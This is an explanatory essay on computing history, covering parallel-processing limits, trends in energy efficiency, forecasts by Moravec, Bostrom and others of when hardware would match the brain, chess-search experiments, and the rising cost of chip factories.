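If a program takes 20 hours on one processor and 95 percent of the work can be divided, 19 hours of work can be shared among processors, but the remaining hour cannot. Ten processors finish the job in 2.9 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast as one. A hundred processors are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. The job always takes at least an hour, so adding processors can never make it more than 20 times as fast, which is the limit that Saylor Academy, a provider of free online courses, gives for this case.

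Amdahl thought real programs were much harder to divide. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts his estimate that about 40 percent of the instructions in programs of the time had to run in sequence. He believed programmers might halve this share but were unlikely ever to cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that parallel computing could make a program at most five to seven times as fast.

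That conclusion was too pessimistic for many uses because it assumes that people want to solve the same problem in less time. People with more processors often solve a larger problem instead. If the indivisible part stays the same size while the divisible part grows with the number of processors, the amount of work done in a given time rises almost in proportion to that number, a result known as Gustafson's law. In the example above, a hundred processors would do about 95 times as much work in the original 20 hours.

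Which law matters more depends on the task. Drawing an image or searching a huge collection of documents means doing the same thing to many separate pieces of data, so the work can easily be split among many processors. The graphics processors that later became the main hardware for AI were designed for this kind of work. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one gains almost nothing from extra processors.

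### Computations per joule

Once heat limits a chip, its performance depends on how much computation it gets from each unit of energy. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) measured this in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* by dividing the number of computations each computer could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. From ENIAC, the American electronic computer unveiled in 1946, to the machines of 2009, computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law.

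Dennard scaling cannot explain the whole trend in efficiency, which began before chips existed. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, when computers used vacuum tubes, and improved even faster during the change from tubes to transistors.

The 1.57-year figure also hid a slowdown, because only nine of the 63 years came after 2000. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), Koomey reanalyzed the same data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. He attributed the change to the end of Dennard scaling. New figures from the chip company AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched the slower trend almost exactly. Over ten years, computing becomes about 83 times as efficient with a doubling time of 1.57 years, but only about 14 times with one of 2.6 years.

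Multicore chips therefore did not restore the old rate of improvement, as DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* also notes. Studies of other machines give similar results:

- *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for graphics processors over the previous 15 years.
- In *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found 2.29 years for high-performance computers from 2008 to 2023.
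- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers became 1.34 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2025, which means a doubling every 2.4 years.

Prieto and his co-authors also found that performance doubled every 1.85 years, faster than efficiency did, so the power these computers drew doubled roughly every ten years.

Computers were still far from the ultimate physical limits when the slowdown began. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers using electrons as switches could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient. By 2009, according to Koomey and colleagues, their efficiency had increased about 40,000-fold.

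### The end of the free lunch

Before the slowdown, the performance of single processors had grown by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, a rise of over 650-fold. An old program ran faster on each new computer, so programmers benefited without doing anything. According to an article in ACM Queue, mainstream software developers had been able to ignore parallel computing for 30 years.

Software used up much of the gain in speed. According to the National Research Council, software companies tended to use exponentially more storage and processor time to make linear improvements, a pattern engineers call bloat. Faster processors also let programmers choose methods that saved their own time but used more computer time.

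In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Herb Sutter (2005), a software architect at Microsoft, told programmers that this period had ended. Processor makers, he wrote, had "run out of room" with most of their usual ways of making a single processor faster. Programmers who wanted the full benefit of new chips would have to divide their programs into parts that could run at the same time. Sutter called this move to parallel programming the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, which changed how programmers organised code in the 1990s. By Amdahl's law, even a careful rewrite might make a program only slightly faster.

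Until the early 2000s, ordinary programs generally became faster without any effort from programmers. After that, only programs that already divided their work well among processor cores continued to do so.

The earlier speed gains had also discouraged people from building unusual computers. Brooks gives the examples of the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, two designs from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Both failed commercially because ordinary processors soon overtook them. Once ordinary processors were improving more slowly, a specialised chip could keep its lead for longer.

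The National Research Council found that chips designed for a single application were about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors made with similar manufacturing technology. But designing a single-application chip typically cost $20 million to $50 million, which only a product with very large sales could recover.

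## 1976 to 2005: predictions that hardware would match the brain

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, a robotics student at Stanford, was trying to make a computer see, and he concluded that his machine was far too slow. Over the next thirty years he used the falling price of computing to forecast machine intelligence. He estimated how many operations per second the brain's work would require, then extended the price trend to predict when people could afford a computer that fast.

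### The million-fold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) used two methods to compare the human nervous system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

Moravec based one calculation on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. He judged from the thickness of the visual cortex that it applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to every point of each image. That makes 10 billion operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a program can skip operations that a part of the image does not need.

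In his other calculation, Moravec counted changes of state. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, so the brain can change 40 trillion bits a second. A PDP-10 could change at most about 10 million. He put the difference at a factor of about a million.

He thought ten years would be enough to close the gap. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected new mass markets for cheap processors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand such machines in 1976 and the equivalent of a million in 1986.

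This price forecast failed badly. According to Moravec's later figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS, roughly what he thought it bought in 1976. He seems to have greatly overrated the cheap machines of 1976.

Moravec argued that faster computers would make machine intelligence easier to develop, not that speed alone would produce it. He compared AI to early aviation, where inventors with weak engines had to design nearly perfect wings, while "with enough power anything will fly". Researchers with fast computers could likewise try crude methods, see which worked and improve them.

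*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, an unsigned reply dated 29 May 1976, survives in the computer files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's supervisor. It doubted that existing ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and said that existing computers might achieve it if people programmed them well enough. It also proposed a test: if Moravec lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate a vision program that worked slowly. On his figures, a PDP-10 could do all the brain's processing of one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

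This is a good objection, because a slow computer with enough memory can do whatever a fast one can if it runs for long enough. It leaves Moravec with the weaker claim that slow machines make research slow. A researcher who waits two days for each image cannot try many ideas. The comments come close to accepting this, granting that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

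### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The best-known version is in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and goes as follows:

1. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections a second.
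2. A robot vision program uses about 100 instructions for one such detection. A computer therefore needs a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina.
3. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching it takes 100,000 times 1,000 MIPS. That is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

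This allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec agreed was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does without simulating each cell. In 1998 programmers could write such programs for the first stages of vision, but nobody knew how to write them for most of the brain.

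To predict when hardware would match the brain, Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. He chose a low price because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. Starting from 1 MIPS for $1,000 in 1990, the price of computing would have to halve 26.6 times. Moravec reported that computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the price would be reached in 2043, 2030 and 2017 respectively. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

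Moravec expected intelligence to take longer than hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his forecasts had changed since the 1970s. His 1974 draft put the brain at about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second and proposed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which might reach that speed in ten years for a few billion dollars. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, got 10 trillion, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. Scaling by volume instead then raised the figure to 100 trillion.

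Moravec's predicted date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s mainly because he had stopped expecting anyone to pay for an enormous machine. If computing power doubles every 18 months, cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than thirty years, while a hundredfold higher target adds about ten.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The same paper attributes AI's slow progress to the computers its researchers used, which stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990 while computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful. The researchers had used the whole gain to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Their machines cost a few million dollars in the 1960s. A VAX minicomputer cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, a Sun workstation about $10,000 in the middle of the decade, and a personal computer of the same power $1,000 in 1990. Grants had shrunk in the 1970s, and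 when money returned, more research groups were sharing it. Some researchers also believed, as McCarthy did, that the machines were already fast enough.

After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

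The economist Robin Hanson, whose comments appear with the paper, asked whose computer determined the rate of progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each and the cost of computing halves every year. Each researcher would have 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would each have about 100 times as much computing and reach that level in year 14, but he did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He therefore treated researchers' labour as a requirement in addition to raw computing power.

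Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from chess, vision and speech, which many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where faster hardware might not help. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he still called computing "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

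The evidence for the stall is fairly convincing for sensing. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec argues that the belief that hardware was adequate is plausible for reasoning but "preposterous" for sight and hearing, which take in megabytes of data every second. He had little evidence of a stall in reasoning. Even for sensing, faster computers and programs that learned from examples arrived together in the 1990s, so we can't separate their effects by timing alone. Moravec thought the faster computers had made these programs practical.

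### Other forecasts from the same trend

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gordon Bell and Jim Gray of Microsoft forecast the next fifty years of computing. They used Peter Cochrane's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has 10 terabytes of memory, and wrote that computers could have these capabilities by 2047 if trends continued. They had in mind a wearable device that would recall everything its owner read, heard and saw. They did not predict that it would think like a person.

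Bell and Gray's date allows for a slowdown. They put growth at 60 percent a year, and at that rate personal computers, which ran at 100 MIPS in 1997, would reach 10¹⁵ operations a second in about 2031. Fifty years of such growth would make computers 10 billion times as powerful, but the increase they called "safe to predict" was only 100,000-fold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much bolder case. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that machines far cleverer than people in practically every field might arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower estimate of what the brain's work requires. For an upper estimate he supposed that a computer has to handle every signal between neurons:

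10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months. Supercomputers would then reach the lower estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain between 2004 and 2008, and the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten more years for access to such machines. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them in software by about 2012.

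He thought Moore's law had little predictive value more than fifteen years ahead. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was more confident. He argued that exponential growth in computing does not depend on chips, because whenever one technology nears its limits, another takes over. In his account, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors and single transistors to integrated circuits, while computing kept getting cheaper. Moravec's price data, which run from 1900 to 1997, show the same long trend, with growth speeding up.

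The data support Kurzweil's description of the past, but they support his forecast less strongly, because a few successful changes of technology do not guarantee that another will be ready when it is needed. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to begin replacing ordinary transistors within about a decade, but they did not, and processor clock speeds stopped rising.

Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, illustrates doubling with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The total is 18 million trillion grains, which would require rice fields covering twice the Earth's surface. The legend shows that repeated doubling grows faster than people expect. The emperor cannot deliver that much rice, so it also shows why doubling stops.

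The table compares the forecasts with what happened. Its last column uses the launch prices and advertised peak speeds of graphics cards: AMD's Radeon HD 4850 ($199 in 2008, 1 trillion operations a second), Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti ($699 in 2017, 11 trillion) and Nvidia's RTX 3080 ($699 in 2020, about 119 trillion).

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted hardware | Leading supercomputers reached it | About $1,000 of hardware reached it |
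|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million machine by 1986 | By 1997 | About 2008 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | Early 2000s | About 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer before 2030 | 2005 | About 2020, at low precision |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10¹⁵ | Wearable computer by 2047 | 2008 | Not by 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | Supercomputer between 2015 and 2024 | 2018 | Not by 2025 |

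The dates in the last column favour the forecasters because they are based on the graphics card alone, not the whole computer, and on its peak speed, which it reaches only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The RTX 3080's figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for neural networks but not for much scientific work. Moravec had measured computers on a mix of ordinary programs, and by that standard a $1,000 machine was still well short of his target in 2020.

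With these allowances, the hardware forecasts after 1976 were fairly accurate. Bostrom correctly predicted when supercomputers would reach each of his two estimates of the brain's computing power. In a 2005 postscript he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he added that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 percent likely.

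### Chess as an early test

Researchers could use chess to measure how much extra computing power improved a program, because players have numerical ratings. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, so chess programs were not limited to 1 MIPS during those thirty years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978) reports that a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 on a computer about 20 times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs.

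Programmers disagreed about how to use the power. Some tried to make programs recognise patterns and plan as people do. Others preferred brute force, which means examining nearly every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories used brute force in Belle, a computer whose circuits they designed for chess. By 1980 Belle examined 160,000 positions a second and cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. That year it won the world computer chess championship in a playoff against Chaos, which examined only selected moves. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence to that date that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

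Thompson then measured the effect of depth by having Belle play against a copy of itself that was identical except that it looked further ahead. Chess programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. In the first experiment, at depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In the second, which Thompson ran with Condon at depths of 4 to 9 plies, the gain was 217 points. A player rated that much higher than an opponent scores nearly 80 percent of the possible points.

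Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions to examine by five or six, so the gain comes to about 100 points per doubling of computing power. The longer history of computer chess gives a similar figure. Moravec's chart shows program ratings rising steadily from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences programs could examine grew ten-million-fold. That works out at about 80 points per doubling, including whatever better programming contributed.

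Thompson's experiments were too small to show whether this would continue. Ernst Heinz, who worked at MIT, points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) that each match had only 20 games. By his formula, a score of 15.5 out of 20 is consistent with a true scoring rate anywhere from 59 to 96 percent. He estimated that detecting a decline would take at least 1,000 games per match. He ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths of 5 to 12 plies and found diminishing returns with 95 percent confidence. At greater depths, the side that looked one ply further won less often and drew more.

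Chess programs overtook people despite diminishing returns. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen plies. It also had databases of openings and endgames, and grandmasters had helped its builders tune how it scored positions.

Moravec treated Deep Blue's match against Kasparov as support for his estimate that the brain is equivalent to a 100-million-MIPS computer. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction. With Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's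 power, it would be about one part in 30,000, which is no less plausible, since the brain did not evolve to play chess.

The match showed that a machine could beat the best human player at a difficult intellectual task by searching faster, without thinking much like a human. It was much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Deep Blue had only about 1,000 MIPS for tasks other than chess, and its builders did not claim it was intelligent. Chess also has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can use almost any amount of extra speed to look further ahead. In 1997 nobody had a program for understanding language or everyday situations that improved so reliably with more computing.

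Thompson (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, wrote that chess was "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology". Thompson hoped that Go would succeed where chess had failed and become the fruit fly of AI, a simple case from which researchers learn general principles.

### How uncertain is the brain estimate?

Even people who broadly agreed with Moravec got very different numbers. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, counted signals between columns of about 100 neurons in the cortex and reached 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also suggested scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, a smaller multiple than Moravec used, so this method gives a lower estimate than Moravec's, between 10¹² and 10¹³. Sandberg mistakenly wrote that it showed Moravec's estimate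 was too small.

Moravec defended volume as the better measure because one large neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens of small ones. He admitted that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue, or that the retina's need to be thin and transparent may have limited its computing. When another commenter proposed that structures inside each neuron also compute, Moravec replied that his method already allowed for them, since it started from what the whole retina does. That reply holds only if those structures do no more in the rest of the brain than in the retina.

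Simulating the brain in more detail raises the estimate further. Bostrom calculated in 2005 that extending the Blue Brain project's model of neurons to a whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The estimates therefore range from 10¹² to above 10¹⁹, and forecasters who used the method again after 2020 still worked with very wide ranges.

If computing power keeps doubling, underestimating the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand delays the predicted date by only about ten doublings. But if growth stops before hardware reaches the brain's actual capacity, the prediction will never come true.

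### Hardware without the right program

A fast computer cannot do anything intelligent without a suitable program. Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, reminded Moravec that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had advertised how many logical inferences a second its machines would perform, and that little had come of it. He called speed "just one necessary condition" and listed problems that speed alone would not solve, such as representing complex knowledge.

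Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse, whose brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's, to reach human intelligence, yet by his estimate AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of the power they needed. This is a good reason to think that early AI had to fail, but it does not show that AI will succeed once the power is available. A whale has a larger brain than a person and does not do a person's intellectual work.

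Moravec's stronger argument was that evolution had produced intelligence through small, useful steps, and engineers could do the same while copying some of the answers from biology. This makes success likely eventually, but doesn't show when it will come. Engineers would also need computing power to find the right program, and the brain estimate of 100 million MIPS covers only running a finished one. Moravec partly foresaw this need. He imagined factories where computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would process large sets of training examples and copy the results into many robots.

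Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, objected in 2000 that software does not improve as chips do. His essay *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, described "a reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but indexing took all night.

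Lanier gave three causes. The first was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of connections to disks, and the second was that large programs accumulate old code that works badly with new code. The third was that in many tasks, doubling the size of the problem more than doubles the work. If the work rises with the square of the amount of data, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about 32 times as much data in the same time. A chess program running 1,000 times as fast can search about four plies deeper in the same time.

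Bell and Gray, by contrast, wrote that algorithms had sped up at the same rate as hardware. The two claims are compatible because Bell and Gray measured the operations needed for a fixed task, while Lanier was describing ordinary software whose tasks kept growing. Bell's forecasting record gives Lanier some support. His 1975 predictions of hardware prices were accurate, but his predictions for software such as speech recognition tended to be too optimistic.

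Lanier's objection is most persuasive for programs that people write line by line. He called such software brittle because a small error can make the whole program fail. Moravec expected programmers to write less and less of an intelligent program themselves. He noted that programs for reading print had used hand-made rules on computers running at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples on computers running above 100 MIPS. A program that learns this way can improve with more examples and computing power, even if programmers get no better at writing code.

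## 1977 to 2003: Moore's second law and the rising cost of chip factories

The forecasts of machine intelligence assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, but the factories that made this possible were getting more expensive. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, wrote about the problem in 1977, in a passage that Schaller quotes. Circuits with 262,144 components were already available, and Noyce saw no sign of a slowdown. He thought that when one came, "the laws of economics" were more likely to cause it than "the laws of physics".

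### What doubles, and how fast

In 1995 Moore said that rising cost had become his main worry and called it "another exponential". According to Schaller, a chip factory cost $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, both in 1995 dollars. The cost rose 107-fold in 29 years, or doubled every 4.3 years.

The journalist Philip Ross titled a *Forbes* article "Moore's Second Law". Schaller cites it for the idea that economics would end Moore's law before physics did. He dates the article to 25 March 1995, but 1996 is more likely, because an analyst quoted in it expected Moore's law to end in seven years and gave 2003 as the earliest date. Also, 25 March was a Monday in 1996, and every other *Forbes* issue for which Schaller gives a full date came out on a Monday.

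Moore's second law is also called Rock's law, a name that has been used for at least three different claims. In his 1996 lecture, Moore credited Arthur Rock, an Intel director from the company's beginning, with pointing out that the cost of processing a single wafer rises exponentially. In *5 Commandments*, a review of technology laws for IEEE Spectrum, Ross (2003) described the law as saying that the cost of semiconductor tools doubles every four years. Most later writers apply it to the cost of the whole factory. These costs can rise at different rates. For example, if a new machine costs twice as much but handles twice as many wafers, the cost per wafer stays the same.

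Writers also disagree about the rate. Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, credited Moore with saying that the cost of making chips doubles every three years. Inflation probably explains much of the difference. Moore recalled that in 1968 Intel equipped its first factory and developed its first products and processes for $3 million. In 1996 he put the cost of a reasonably efficient factory at about $1.5 billion. That is a 500-fold rise, or a doubling every 3.1 years. US consumer prices rose about 4.5-fold over the same period, so the doubling time after adjusting for inflation is about four years.

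### Why fabs became so expensive

Moore based his figures on a fab that processes 5,000 wafers a week. A plant of about that size can balance the output of its machines so none stands idle for long. By 1996 the equipment for such a plant cost well over a billion dollars, and the building added $300 million to $500 million.

Lithography machines rose most steeply in price. One cost $12,000 when Intel started and about $7 million in 1996. The newer machine processed roughly the same number of wafers an hour, but the wafers were larger and the printing was far finer. Fabs also needed more machines because each wafer went through more steps. Moore (2003) recalled in *Keynote Transcript* that early chips of the type that later became standard needed only five masks, the patterns that a lithography machine prints one after another. By 2003 they needed 25, so a fab with the same output had to do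 five times as much printing.

Physical limits often appeared first as higher costs. Engineers had expected optical lithography to fail at features below one micrometre, about twice the wavelength of the light they used, but they got past that point with ultraviolet light and better lenses. In 1996 Moore considered X-rays, electron beams and ion beams as possible successors to optical lithography. He found them about equally unattractive because each would raise costs dramatically and waste much of what the industry had learned.

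By 2003 the industry was developing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light with less than a tenth of the wavelength then used in production. No material is transparent enough at that wavelength to make a lens, and air absorbs the light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. Each mirror is made of about 88 layers. Moore joked that the technology would at least keep the industry on its exponential curve for the cost of lithography tools. Engineers could get around many physical obstacles if someone paid enough, so Noyce's choice between physics and economics was less clear-cut than it sounded.

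### How a more expensive fab can make cheaper transistors

Fab costs can rise exponentially while transistors keep getting cheaper. The share of the fab's cost that each transistor has to repay is:

capital cost per transistor = cost of the fab / (wafers processed over its life × working transistors per wafer)

If the number of wafers stays the same, the result depends on whether the cost of the fab or the number of working transistors per wafer grows faster.

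| Working transistors per wafer double every | Fab cost doubles every 4 years | Fab cost doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Capital cost per transistor halves every 4 years | Halves every 6 years |
| 3 years | Halves every 12 years | Does not fall |

Between 1977 and 1987, fab costs rose almost as fast as the number of transistors per chip, increasing about 1.7-fold for every doubling. If manufacturers had achieved each doubling entirely by packing components more densely, the capital cost per transistor would have fallen by 15 percent. But part of each doubling came from making chips larger, which does not put more transistors on a wafer. Manufacturers had to make up the difference with larger wafers and better yields.

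Moore's 1996 lecture shows how much yield affected the cost of a chip. His example was a square chip, 0.7 inches on a side, made on an 8-inch wafer that cost about $3,000 to process. With one defect per square centimetre, the wafer produced about three good chips, at $1,000 each. With a tenth as many defects, it produced about 70, at $43 each. By reducing defects this much, a chipmaker could cut the cost of a chip by more than 95 percent on similar equipment.

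Smaller features had a similar effect. Intel made its Pentium processor on three successive generations of technology, and by 1995 the chip took up a quarter of its 1992 area. A wafer could then hold at least four times as many chips, so it could have cost four times as much without making each chip more expensive. The new version also ran at twice the clock speed and used a third of the power.

Larger wafers raised the price of a fab without raising the cost of silicon by as much. Moore guessed that equipping a fab for 12-inch wafers would cost about $2.5 billion, roughly double the cost at the time. But a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so equipment costs per square inch would hardly have changed.

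For buyers of personal computers, the gains far outweighed the rising cost of chip factories. By Moore's figures, a personal computer cost $225 for each million instructions per second in 1991 and $11 in 1995.

### Who would pay

A company has to pay for a fab before it sells any chips made there, and Schaller reports that advanced fabs became obsolete in three to five years. A $1.5 billion plant that processes 5,000 wafers a week makes 1.3 million wafers in five years, so the plant costs about $1,150 per wafer. If it is obsolete after three years, it costs about $1,900 per wafer. Either amount is a large part of the $3,000 that Moore gave as the cost of a processed wafer. Running the plant at half capacity doubles the plant cost per wafer.

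Chipmakers therefore tried to keep their fabs full, even when demand was weak. Since they could not quickly add or remove capacity, changes in demand caused large swings in price. Schaller compares the result to farming, with its alternating shortages and surpluses.

The second law thus depends on what people will pay for computing. A company will build a fab that costs twice as much only if it expects chip sales to repay the investment. Moore estimated that supplying chips for 100 million personal computers a year, about the market predicted for the end of the century, would take 40 fabs costing $60 billion. He thought each extra dollar of investment should bring in about a dollar of extra revenue. The industry had invested about $35 billion in 1995 and planned to invest $40 billion to $50 billion a year after that. At that ratio, its revenue, then about $150 billion a year, would have to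 grow by roughly $40 billion to $50 billion every year.

Such growth was already in doubt. Computer companies had come to take double-digit growth for granted, but in April 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Improvements and the Real Truth of Moore's Law* reported that the research firm Dataquest expected the American home computer market to grow by only 8 percent that year.

Moore also calculated that if chip sales kept rising by about 15 percent a year, they would reach 1 percent of world output around 2000, 10 percent around 2025 and 100 percent by about 2040. He concluded that growth had to slow and said he was more concerned about economic limits than technical ones. This argument applies to total spending on chips. Even if that spending stopped growing, transistors could keep getting cheaper, so the industry could sell more of them for the same money.

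Companies could also share the cost. In the mid-1990s IBM was building a plant with Toshiba, and Motorola was building one with Siemens. The more lasting solution was the foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The economics blog Conversable Economist, summarising a 2025 paper by Brian Albrecht and colleagues, explains that a foundry combines orders from many customers whose demand rises and falls at different times, so it can keep its machines busier than a company that makes only its own chips. It also spreads its research costs over more sales. Designers such as Nvidia can use the newest technology without building an advanced fab, which now costs more than $10 billion.

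Companies that used foundries still had to pay to design their chips. Moore reported that the cost of developing an Intel processor roughly doubled with each generation, and that the Pentium Pro of 1995 had cost well over 100 times as much to develop as the 8080 of the early 1970s. If a company spends $200 million on a design and sells 200,000 chips, the design cost is $1,000 per chip. Falling transistor prices therefore gave the most help to processors sold in large numbers.

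### What happened to the forecasts

Ross had quoted the analyst Dan Hutcheson, president of VLSI Research, a company that studied the chip industry. Hutcheson predicted that the price per transistor would bottom out between 2003 and 2005. After that, he said, there would be "no economic point" in making transistors smaller. This reasoning left out the fact that smaller transistors were still faster and used less power at the time, so buyers might have wanted them even at the same price.

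Transistors kept getting much cheaper until the 2010s, later than Hutcheson had predicted. In an October 2003 keynote, *Moore's Law*, he gave the average price of a transistor as 7.8 millionths of a dollar in 1995 and 0.2 millionths in 2002, which means it halved every 16 months. In 2002, the year before the earliest date he had predicted for the minimum, the price fell by 49 percent.

Prices alone are weak evidence of costs, because chipmakers with idle fabs may sell at a loss. Chip sales were about $141 billion in 2002, less than in 1995, though buyers got roughly 35 times as many transistors. In his keynote, Hutcheson called the falling average price of a chip a profitability problem. Some of the fall in transistor prices after 2000 therefore came at the expense of chipmakers' profits.

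The industry's move from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the late 1990s also contributed to falling prices. According to a speaker whose talk the National Academies published, this change increased the yearly fall in the price of processing from 21 to 29 percent, and in the price of memory from 30 to 41 percent. Memory prices fell by 60 percent a year between 1995 and 1999, so the shorter cycle cannot explain all of the decline.

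The projection Schaller gave of a $10 billion fab by 2005, in 1995 dollars, also failed. It assumed that costs would grow faster than the past record supported. If the cost had doubled every 4.3 years from $1.5 billion in 1995, it would have reached only $7.5 billion in 2005. Reaching $10 billion requires starting from the $3 billion plant that Schaller expected someone to begin building by 1998 and doubling its cost every four years.

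In 2003 a leading fab still cost little more than $3 billion. In a review that year, Ross found that fab costs had levelled off in the late 1990s and that fab cost per transistor was still falling steeply. The levelling off weakens the case for Rock's law as a regular trend, because if fab costs had doubled every four years, they would have more than doubled between 1998 and 2003.

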